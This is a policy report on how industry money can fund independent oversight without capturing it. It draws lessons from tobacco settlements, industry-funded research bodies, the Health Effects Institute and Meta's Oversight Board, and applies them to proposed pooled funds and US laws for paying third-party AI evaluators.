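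Payments rise by at least 3% a year for inflation but fall as cigarette sales decline, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. If sales drop by 8% in a year, payments fall by about 5%. Colorado received $77.0 million in 2025 and expects $68.5 million in 2027, a fall of 11%, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *2026 Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement Forecast*.

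When a state simply sells its settlement payments, investors bear the risk that falling cigarette sales will reduce the payments. But many states sold only some of their payments and still depend on the rest, so they keep an interest in cigarette sales. California and New York also backed some of their bonds with a promise to ask legislators for money if the payments fell short, so taxpayers could lose money if smoking declined faster than expected.

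The states' dependence on the industry became obvious in 2003. An Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned it might not be able to make its next settlement payment. More than 30 attorneys general, whose offices had fought the industry a few years earlier, asked for a smaller bond, and the judge reduced it.

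Many states have raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in public places since the settlement, but it also gave them a reason to keep the tobacco companies solvent. A government that borrowed against future income from an AI levy would have a similar reason to avoid restricting a profitable model.

### California's research programme

California taxed cigarettes to pay for research a decade before the settlement. In 1988 voters approved Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on each packet and reserved 5% of the proceeds for research on tobacco-related disease. The University of California runs the resulting Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program, and outside scientists judge the applications. Tobacco companies cannot choose the researchers or withhold the tax.

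The main threat to the programme came from elected politicians. In the mid-1990s Governor Pete Wilson and the legislature moved money from the research and education accounts to medical care. Health groups sued, and a state appeals court ruled in 1996 that the diversion violated the terms voters had approved. The groups could win because Proposition 99 stated what each account was for, a protection the states' settlement money lacked.

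Politicians can also attack individual research projects. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, whose work the programme has supported, used a grant from the federal National Cancer Institute to study tobacco companies' donations to state politicians. In 1995 a committee of the House of Representatives tried to stop the grant. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (2009), by Anne Landman and Glantz, describes this as part of an industry campaign that worked through third parties and also included advertising and lawsuits. Glantz is not a neutral source, since he was the target, but the paper draws on the industry's internal documents.

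Politicians had an obvious stake in a study of their own donors. Even a failed attempt to interfere with such research can discourage other researchers, who may choose a safer subject without having to explain why. An AI fund would face this risk if it paid for research on developers' lobbying, or on a model that a government department already used. A rule keeping officials out of decisions on individual projects would therefore have to cover legislators too.

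Like the British gambling levy, California's programme loses income when people buy less of the harmful product. Voters eased the shortage in 2016 by raising the tax by $2 a packet and giving part of the proceeds to research.

### Research bodies that tobacco companies chose to fund

The American Legacy Foundation got industry money because companies had lost control of the money, whereas companies funded two other bodies because they wanted those bodies to exist.

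In January 1954, soon after experiments had shown that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the cigarette makers published a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research into tobacco and health. The body they created became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Outside scientists on an advisory board selected most of its grants, but the companies' lawyers helped choose a separate group of "special projects" that could be useful in court.

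Many of the council's grants paid for respectable research on the basic biology of cancer and other diseases, but much of it had little to do with whether cigarettes caused them. The companies could cite this research as proof that they took the question seriously while still describing the answer as uncertain. K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists with council grants in *What Scientists Funded by the Tobacco Industry Believe About the Hazards of Cigarette Smoking* (1991). The great majority of those who replied believed smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases.

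The council could therefore benefit the companies without corrupting its scientists. As in the gambling example, a funder can protect itself by paying honest people to study something else. The settlement closed the council and, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, forbids the companies from re-forming it. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had used the council in a decades-long scheme to deceive the public.

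#### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro cigarettes outside the United States, tried a different design in 2017. It pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Its first president was Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official who had helped develop the international treaty on tobacco control. The foundation's rules gave it control over its own research, but the WHO advised governments not to work with it.

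Philip Morris International pledged to fund the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World for 12 years but later reduced the yearly amount, so even a long pledge did not secure the foundation's income. Until the company stopped paying, it was in effect the foundation's only funder. The foundation concentrated on helping smokers switch to less harmful products, some of which the company sells. That aim may well be good for smokers, but it gave the company a reason to pay even if it did not influence any result. *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2019), by Tess Legg and colleagues, examined the foundation's tax return and found that it spent more on communications than on research grants in 2018.

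In 2023 the company made a final payment of $122.5 million and ended the agreement. The next year the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and announced that it would accept no more tobacco money. The company can no longer punish the foundation by withholding a payment, but the foundation still depends on money from that one company and developed its research priorities while the company was funding it.

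#### Industry ties and conclusions about passive smoking

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared the conclusions of 106 reviews with the reviewers' ties to the tobacco industry, such as funding or repeated participation in symposia it had sponsored. A review article summarises the existing research on a question, so different reviewers should have much the same evidence.

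| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| Without industry ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |

The odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high for authors with industry ties, after adjusting for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16 to 476, so the exact size of the difference is very uncertain, but even the low end is large. The gambling studies in the previous section found no comparable difference.

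The comparison cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. The industry could have sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful and paid them to write and speak. Readers would see the same biased set of reviews either way. Disclosure would have helped them, but only about a quarter of the reviews named a funding source.

Rules against bribery or pressure would not prevent this kind of selection. A developer could find evaluators who sincerely believe its models are safe, give them generous contracts and never ask them to change a sentence. If a pooled fund chose the evaluators instead, the developer could not fill the field with people who already agreed with it, though it could still pay for reports outside the fund.

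## Keeping sponsors apart from the science they fund

Tobacco companies may have got favourable reviews of passive smoking by paying scientists who already agreed with them. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the study of those reviews, later worked on a much larger comparison of medical research. She and her colleagues found that studies sponsored by a drug or device maker are more likely to favour its product, even if their methods look as sound as those of other studies. If readers can't detect a sponsor's influence by checking the methods, it is safer to keep the sponsor out of decisions about the research. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit that studies air pollution, has taken vehicle makers' money since 1980 while trying to keep them out of such decisions.

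### The funding effect in drug trials

Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. For its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with those that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

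The reviewers reported risk ratios, meaning the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
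| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The result on harms is too uncertain to be of much use.

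The reviewers also used standard checks to see whether flaws in the studies could explain the gap, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. Industry-sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the flaws these checks measure could not explain the bias.

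A company can influence a trial in ways that these checks miss. It can compare its drug with a placebo instead of the best rival, give the rival at too low a dose, or measure the outcome on which its drug is likely to do best. It can also leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. The 27% gap may also have a more innocent cause, since companies may pay for large trials only when earlier work suggests that a drug will succeed. The review could not separate these causes, so the gap does not measure dishonesty.

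Still, the finding weakens Collins and colleagues' argument that readers can judge industry-funded gambling research by its methods. An AI developer could likewise choose an easy test and pay an evaluator to run it flawlessly.

The estimate has been fairly stable as the evidence has grown. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* summarises an earlier version of the review, which used 48 papers and put the ratio for effectiveness at 1.24. Cochrane had not updated the 2017 version by August 2026. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding.

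The figures would probably be lower for less prominent trials, because successes attract more citations. Mixed-funding trials may also test different kinds of treatment. But four out of five of them still favoured the company's product, so adding public money is unlikely to be enough if the company keeps its influence over the design.

### How the Health Effects Institute works

In the late 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry disagreed about the health effects of exhaust fumes. The head of the agency and the companies' chief executives wanted research that both sides could trust, so in 1980 they created HEI. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired.

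The EPA and the vehicle industry traditionally each pay about half of HEI's core budget. At around the time of its best-known project, in 2000, the industry's half came from 28 companies, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Synopsis of Research Report 94, Part II*. The sponsors pay HEI, which then decides how to spend the money. A federal grant record on HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts and grants, describes the process in detail:

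1. HEI writes a research plan every five years, after consulting the EPA, its industry sponsors and others.
2. Its Research Committee invites proposals on topics from the plan, usually once a year. Each call leads to between four and eight studies.
3. Independent scientists assess the proposals. The committee then makes its own assessment and selects the winners, and HEI's board approves the selection after checking how the committee made it.
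4. The Research Committee oversees the studies while they are under way.
5. A separate Review Committee examines each finished study and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes the study and the commentary together.

HEI has a second committee because scientists who chose a study and supervised it for several years may be reluctant to admit that it went badly. The Review Committee has no such stake. Its commentary also addresses one of the problems that the Cochrane review found, which is that sponsored studies more often drew conclusions their results did not support. If a company quotes an overconfident sentence from an HEI study, its critics can find the correction in the same report.

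HEI publishes all results, positive or negative, so a sponsor cannot suppress a study it dislikes. Publishing everything would be a considerable change for AI evaluation, where developers may restrict what an evaluator can publish. HEI has released findings that were awkward for its sponsors, which include vehicle makers. In 2010 its review of research on traffic pollution found strong evidence that exposure makes children's asthma worse. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study which found that national limits on exhaust emissions, which vehicle makers have to follow, had probably reduced harm to newborn babies, while short-term local measures against congestion had made little difference.

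#### The sponsors' remaining influence

HEI's sponsors still have some influence. According to a slide presentation by the Health Effects Institute, the EPA's head and the core industry sponsors must agree to the members of the board. The board then appoints both committees without consulting the sponsors. A vehicle maker therefore cannot choose the scientists who judge a study, but the industry can object to the board members who do.

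This is probably an acceptable drawback if it gets two opponents to trust the same institution. Each side can block a director who is too close to the other. In 2025, the directors were mostly academics and former public officials, and none worked for a vehicle maker. The arrangement would work less well if both sponsors wanted the same thing. AI developers and a government eager for rapid growth might easily agree on a board that asked few difficult questions.

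HEI's sponsors also help shape its five-year plan, and their influence over the choice of questions would be hard to spot from published results, as in gambling research. HEI has good reason to consult companies because they know which engines and fuels are coming. An AI fund could consult developers for the same reason, but it should publish their suggestions and let its research committee add topics the developers would prefer to avoid.

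According to HEI Energy, HEI uses the same structure for its newer work on oil and gas, with a separate pair of committees to select and review the studies. A small organisation can afford this separation, since HEI's total income was about $13 million in the year to June 2025. An AI fund could have one panel to choose evaluators and approve their tests, and another to check the finished reports. The second panel would need people who understand the tests but had no part in choosing them, and such people may be hard to find in a small field.

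### The reanalysis of the Six Cities study

HEI's hardest test came from two studies it had not commissioned. In 1993, Douglas Dockery and colleagues at Harvard published *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). The second study used American Cancer Society records on more than 500,000 people and found a similar but smaller difference.

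In 1997 the EPA relied heavily on these studies when it set the first national limits on fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs. Many industries would have to spend a lot to comply. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the findings and demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised to keep participants' health records confidential. The EPA, Congress and industry asked HEI to have the work checked, according to DieselNet, a website on engine emissions.

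#### Access to the data

HEI arranged an independent check of the studies, which avoided both publishing the records and asking everyone to trust the original researchers. An expert panel chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Harvard and the American Cancer Society then gave the team their confidential data under HEI's management, according to the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff. Industry did not see anyone's medical history.

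The team first audited the Six Cities data against the original paperwork. In a sample of about 250 participants, it found two errors in dates of death and two in causes of death. It found more errors in the records of exposure to dust and fumes at work, with 14 and 15 discrepancies in 249 questionnaires. The team then recalculated the main results and tried many other statistical methods and possible explanations.

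| Study | Extra deaths in the most polluted city, as first published | Same comparison in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 26% | 28% |
| American Cancer Society | 17% | 18% |

The main findings held up, but the team also found complications. The link between pollution and death was stronger among people with less education. In the American Cancer Society data, the link weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide, a gas that often comes from the same sources as fine particles. These results left open which pollutants did the damage and who was most at risk. They also make the reanalysis more believable, because a team that only wanted to defend the original studies would have had little reason to look for them.

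#### How industry and politicians responded

HEI published the reanalysis in 2000, and its industry sponsors kept funding the institute. Krewski later led another HEI study that extended the American Cancer Society research to 18 years of deaths and again linked them to fine particles. Other researchers have since found similar results in different data, including records from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.

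The political fight continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 the House of Representatives' science committee subpoenaed the data behind the same studies, as Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013) reported. Its chairman, Lamar Smith, wanted to give the data to scientists he described as independent, although an independent team had finished examining them 13 years earlier. In 2018 the EPA proposed to limit its use of studies whose raw data were not public. It adopted a version of this rule in January 2021, but a federal court struck it down less than a month later.

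Critics reasonably argued that research behind expensive rules should be open to checking. The HEI arrangement met this demand for anyone willing to accept a trusted team's findings, but not for people who insisted on choosing the team themselves. Any arrangement that protected the participants' privacy would probably have had the same limit.

The episode is good evidence that an institution with industry funding can publish a result that much of industry wanted refuted. But it was an easier test for HEI's own sponsors than it may seem, because much fine-particle pollution came from power plants and factories, whose owners were not HEI's core sponsors. Vehicle makers, especially those that built diesel engines, had something to lose, but other industries had at least as much.

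AI evaluators could handle confidential data the way HEI did. A developer may have good reasons not to publish its training records or its users' conversations, but a second team could examine them under a duty of confidentiality and publish its conclusions. But Harvard and the American Cancer Society agreed to share their data, and HEI could not have forced them to. A developer with something to hide might refuse, so an AI fund would need a legal right to the records.

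### HEI's dependence on its sponsors

The committees protect individual studies, but the sponsors still decide whether HEI has money. No law requires vehicle makers to contribute. HEI had 24 industry sponsors in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), and 19 vehicle and engine makers sponsored it in 2025. Mergers could account for some of the decline, and industry funding has held up recently. The government's share has changed more.

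| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for core research on air pollution | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for research on energy | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Other income | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| **Total** | **$13.0 million** | **$13.3 million** |

The EPA's share of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI) combined funding from the EPA and industry fell from 45% to 30% in one year. The timing of payments may explain part of the drop, but the longer trend is also downward. In 2011, the EPA awarded HEI $25 million over five years (Environmental Protection, *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality*, 2011), and it gave the same amount for 2015 to 2020 (EPA, *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*, 2019). The award that began in September 2025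 is worth $15 million over five years. If the EPA spreads it evenly and industry keeps paying $5.3 million a year, the EPA's share will be about 36%.

HEI can therefore become more dependent on industry even if no company increases its contribution. Capping industry's contributions at the level of public funding would prevent this, but it would also reduce the combined contributions from about $8.3 million a year to $6 million, leaving HEI with less money for research.

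The EPA's total payments to HEI rose in 2025 because it spent more on energy contracts. But HEI cannot simply use that money to replace a lost grant for studies of traffic pollution. The shift gave the government more influence over which subjects HEI could afford to study, even though the committees still selected and reviewed the work.

The government's priorities can also change with an election. The EPA began to break up its Office of Research and Development in July 2025, and E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported concern about the effect on research. That office had helped fund HEI, but the new grant came from the EPA's air office, which writes the rules that HEI's research may support or undermine. The grant record lists clean air, American energy dominance and bringing back car industry jobs as its three goals. HEI's design works best when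 its two sponsors want different answers, and a government that puts the industry's growth first does less to balance the industry's influence.

HEI has little protection against a sudden loss of income. In the year to June 2025 it spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its unrestricted reserves of $2.1 million would cover only about seven weeks of spending. It was still recruiting staff and announcing fellowships in November 2026, so the cut in EPA grants has not closed it. But if the EPA or several large companies withdrew at short notice, HEI might have to stop commissioning studies long before it found another sponsor. A levy would secure the industry funding by making contributions compulsory, but the government funding would remain at risk unless lawmakers guaranteed it too.

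#### Why a few successes are not enough

HEI's supporters often cite the reanalysis, but one case is weak evidence about its research as a whole. HEI's numbered series of research reports had reached 235 by December 2025. The reanalysis would look the same even if sponsors had subtly influenced the choice of topics in a fifth of them.

Researchers could test HEI more directly by using the Cochrane method to compare its studies with others on the same pollutant and health problem that either industry alone or the government had funded. If HEI's results resembled those of studies without industry money, separation would look effective. Researchers would still have to allow for differences in the research questions. Without such a test, the case for HEI's design rests on sound reasoning and some impressive examples, which is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment provided for randomly assigning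 auditors.

### Meta's Oversight Board trust

Facebook, now Meta, tried another way to protect an overseer from its funder. Its Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its broader recommendations.

Facebook, now Meta, did not want to pay the members of its Oversight Board directly. *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) explains that Facebook set up a Delaware trust and a separate company to employ staff and sign contracts with members. Meta gave the trust $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. According to the Oversight Board, the gifts are irrevocable and the trustees may use them only to run the board. Kalkar and colleagues add that Meta cannot dismiss a member, because the trustees must consent before a contract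 ends.

These protections are strong for money that Meta has already paid. If the board orders Meta to restore a post, the company cannot retaliate by taking back this year's budget, but it can decide how much to give next time.

In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years to its Oversight Board. In May 2026 the board announced further funding to secure its work through 2028. Reuters put the amount at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year. In the announcement, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, one of the board's chairs, thanked the company for accepting a level of public scrutiny that others had not. A chair who has to ask the company for money would find it hard to say much else.

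Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and told board members that it might stop paying after that. Staff expected layoffs. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases and policy questions. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be a developer that kept paying the agreed fee but provided fewer models to test.

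Platformer reported that Meta was trying to save money for AI data centres and moving more of its moderation from people to automated systems, so the cuts may not have been punishment for the board's decisions. But an overseer that loses staff can do less whatever the funder's motive, and its members may still wonder whether a milder ruling would have helped.

The board could reduce its dependence on Meta by working for other companies. One option discussed was for the trust to create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that work for AI companies would require changes to the board's legal documents, and that Meta had not acted on them. Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019) bars amendments to the board's charter without the company's consent. Meta can therefore reduce its payments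 while making it harder for the board to find another source of income. HEI is freer to seek other income and has taken money from foundations, oil companies and international bodies for separate projects.

The two institutions protect different decisions from their sponsors.

| Decision | Health Effects Institute | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | EPA and each company | Meta |
| Holder of the money | HEI, once the sponsors pay | An irrevocable trust |
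| Choice of examiner | Research Committee, with the board's approval | Meta helped choose the first members; the board and trustees choose later ones |
| Question | Research Committee, within a plan on which sponsors are consulted | The board, from users' appeals and Meta's referrals |
| Publication | HEI publishes every study with a commentary | The board publishes its decisions |
| Renewal | EPA and each company | Meta |

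Both let sponsors decide how much to give and whether to renew, and these are the decisions that have caused trouble. Meta could have avoided much of this with an endowment like Truth Initiative's, but it would have had to give far more. At a spending rate of 4% a year, the $280 million it had pledged by 2022 would support only about $11 million a year. An annual budget of $30 million would need an endowment of $750 million.

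A cheaper option is to make companies pay well in advance. Suppose an AI fund with a budget of $200 million a year always had to hold the next two years' money in an irrevocable trust. Developers would provide $400 million at the start, and then $200 million a year to replace what the fund spent. If they stopped paying, evaluators could keep working on a full budget for two more years while a court or legislature dealt with the dispute. Voluntary sponsors could still let the money run out, as Meta may do after 2028, so the advance would be much more useful if the law also required the annual payments.

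## Proposals to pool industry money for AI evaluation

The designers of a fund for AI evaluators must decide whether developers can stop paying, as Meta can with its Oversight Board and vehicle makers can with the Health Effects Institute. Of the three main proposals, two would let companies choose whether to join, and the third would make them pay by law. All three would stop a developer from picking its own evaluator, which goes further than the AI auditing laws that California and Illinois passed in 2026.

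### A voluntary fund run by a nonprofit

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, would recruit the first members and provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI safety research fund. Companies might then contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, roughly what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. Donors could also contribute.

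At that rate, companies would together need to spend $400 billion to raise $200 million for evaluators. The formula would also charge OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, very little because they rent much of their computing power. A developer that spent $2 billion on its own equipment and $20 billion on rent would owe only $1 million. The cloud company that owned the rented data centres would owe more, but only if it had joined the fund.

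An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The fund would also approve a set of evaluation methods and assign each evaluator to a different company after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. In a voluntary fund, however, the heaviest sanction is probably expulsion, which would do little to deter a company that already wanted to leave.

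When they wrote the proposal, Koivula was a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, and Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices. SaferAI could plausibly seek work from such a fund. Neither author had an obvious reason to favour developers, but their plan relies on the developers' own forum to get started, and whoever starts a fund usually has a large say in its first rules and appointments.

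### A federal clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse as an intermediary between AI developers and auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee their work, and assign auditors to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the auditors, including new firms.

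The authors expect federal agencies to become less independent, so they want private auditors to do the testing. They cite two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should usually accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

This is a good reason not to rely on a single agency's technical judgement, but it also applies to the clearinghouse. A president who could dismiss its leaders might influence which auditor got the most politically sensitive work. Assigning auditors by public lottery from a qualified pool, as Gujarat does for factories, would leave much less room for such influence than choosing them case by case.

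The Federation of American Scientists is a policy research group, not an auditing firm, so it has no obvious commercial stake in the market the clearinghouse would create.

### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues published the most detailed plan in November 2026. Legislation would require developers to pay an evaluation fee into a pooled fund. The fee would depend on how much evaluation work a company's models were likely to need, and smaller firms would pay less on a sliding scale. Kalkar and colleagues borrowed the sliding scale from the International Accord, an agreement under which clothing brands pay for safety programmes in garment factories.

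Two separate authorities would run the system. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualified as independent verification organisations (IVOs), the term that several American laws and bills use for officially approved evaluators. A fund administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it. The administrator would operate under the oversight body but have its own governors, who could not be developers or evaluators.

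An evaluation would go through these steps:

1. Evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan that names the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
2. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts of interest, rejects bids that fall short on method, security, expertise or staffing. It compares prices only among the bids that remain.
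3. If several evaluators qualify, the committee chooses by rotation or open competition, without favouring those that have had the work before.
4. The developer may object to the chosen evaluator if it can document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it cannot pick a replacement.
5. If the developer refuses to provide some of the evidence, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision.
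6. The fund pays in stages, such as when the evaluator finishes collecting data, delivers its evidence and submits its final assessment. The evaluator earns the same whether the findings are good or bad.

Comparing prices last guards against a common problem in public contracts, where the cheapest bidder wins and then does as little as possible. Paying in stages, however, could seriously harm a small evaluator if a developer delays access to its records. If an evaluation costs $900,000 and the fund pays a third at each stage, that delay would also hold up the evaluator's first $300,000. The plan does let an evaluator report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and the fund should pay in full for such a report.

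#### Five budget accounts

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- Core verification pays for the planned evaluations.
- A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, incident investigations and second opinions on disputed findings.
- Grants for shared methods and new entrants pay for training, reusable tests and better access to information.
- Public reporting pays for summaries of what evaluators find across the industry.
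- Administration and oversight covers security, financial audits, appeals and the cost of assigning work.

The reserve is the most valuable of these accounts, because neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto spending from it. It could pay for back-checks like those that exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. But the plan does not fix each account's share of the budget. In a year with many new models, the administrator could spend nearly everything on core verification and have little left to check whether the results were right. A legal minimum for the reserve's share would prevent this.

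Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in such a fund because they work for organisations in the evaluation field, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, Humane Intelligence and Civitaas Insights. Two of them also organise a project at Virginia State University that provides shared testing methods, which the third account would support. They want the system to cover companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, which would greatly enlarge the market for evaluators like them. These interests don't make the design wrong, but lawmakers should probably ask someone else to estimate how many systems need an evaluation.

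#### How the designs divide the six decisions

| Decision | AI Assessment Fund | Federal clearinghouse | Compulsory fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A formula, possibly 0.05% of AI capital spending | A fee structure for companies that opt in | Fees based on workload and company size, which a public body approves |
| Holder of the money | Independent nonprofit | Clearinghouse | Fund administrator |
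| Choice of examiner | The fund | Clearinghouse | Allocation committee |
| Question | Evaluator, using methods the fund approves | Not among the four main recommendations | Evaluator's plan, which the oversight body checks |
| Publication | No rule proposed | Not among the four main recommendations | A public statement of the result and its limits; the full report goes to the developer and the oversight body |
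| Renewal | Each company | Each company | Legislature |

The designs agree most on who should choose the evaluator and least on renewal, which both voluntary schemes would leave to the developers. Kalkar and colleagues address publication most thoroughly. Under their plan, a developer could not suppress an unfavourable result, but outsiders would see much less of the evidence than they do in a Health Effects Institute report.

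### Why Brundage and colleagues recommend no model

Brundage and colleagues considered many of the same ideas in January 2026. Their alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits include industry levies, pools run by regulators, payment by insurers or by business customers in high-stakes sectors, and combinations of these. They think even a small levy could pay for many more auditors. But they recommend none of these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work and it is unclear which would suit frontier AI. They want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

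They also show why conflict-of-interest rules cannot fully solve the problem while companies pay evaluators directly. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may threaten the auditor's independence. Even an AI evaluator that earned all its income equally from six frontier developers would get about 17% from each, which is above both limits.

Brundage and colleagues' caution about the alternatives is reasonable, since the Gujarat experiment is one of very few good tests of any of them. But while researchers look for something better, companies will by default keep paying their own auditors, and there is more evidence of faults in that arrangement than in a pooled fund. The White House accord's signatories are due to hire auditors in the same month that Brundage and colleagues set as their target for progress.

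A trial could begin before any legislation. If developers commission 40 evaluations next year, they could let a pooled fund choose and pay the evaluators for 20 of them, selected at random, and hire their own for the rest. A second team could then repeat some tests from each group without knowing who had chosen the original evaluator. If the developers' evaluators missed many more problems than the fund's, the case for a levy would be much stronger. Twenty evaluations per group would reveal only a large difference, like the one found in Gujarat.

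Besides the authors who work for evaluators, two work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers paid for audits, and one works for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs.

### What American laws say about choosing and paying auditors

American lawmakers have done far more to decide who may audit AI than who should pay for the audits. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first, which gives a state agency until 2028 to set the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If they do, the IVO may accept payment from them at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the results.

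The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. Auditors will pay a yearly fee, but it may cover only the cost of running the register, so it will not fund evaluations. Reasonable pay from the audited company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars the people doing an audit from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on it.

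Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large frontier developers must "retain" an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The developer therefore chooses the auditor and, if "retain" has its ordinary meaning, pays it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditor must also be "financially independent" of frontier companies. Presumably the auditor may still take a fee from the developer that retains it, so regulators will have to decide how much income from one client is too much.

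| Law or bill | Status | Are audits compulsory? | Who selects the auditor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | No | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay market rates |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | No | No assignment system; the auditor must register | Audited company may pay a reasonable fee |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer, as the client |
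| Connecticut pilot | Enacted May 2026 | No | State approves up to five IVOs | No levy listed |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, every six months for very large developers | Commerce Department licenses the IVOs | No levy listed |

The last two rows follow Kalkar and colleagues' comparison of American measures, which mentions approval of evaluators by a public body in both cases but no industry fund. If Connecticut approves five evaluators but doesn't assign one to each developer, a developer can still look for the most lenient. Congress could close this gap in the FRONTIER AI Act by having the Commerce Department assign evaluators as well as license them.

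#### Audits as legal protection

Some of these laws reward companies for being audited. In California, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system may treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut also offers verified companies some evidentiary support in civil cases. Such rewards may persuade more developers to accept scrutiny, but a developer that chooses and pays its auditor could be buying part of its legal defence. A court can consider who paid for the audit, but it may struggle to tell whether a different auditor would have found more.

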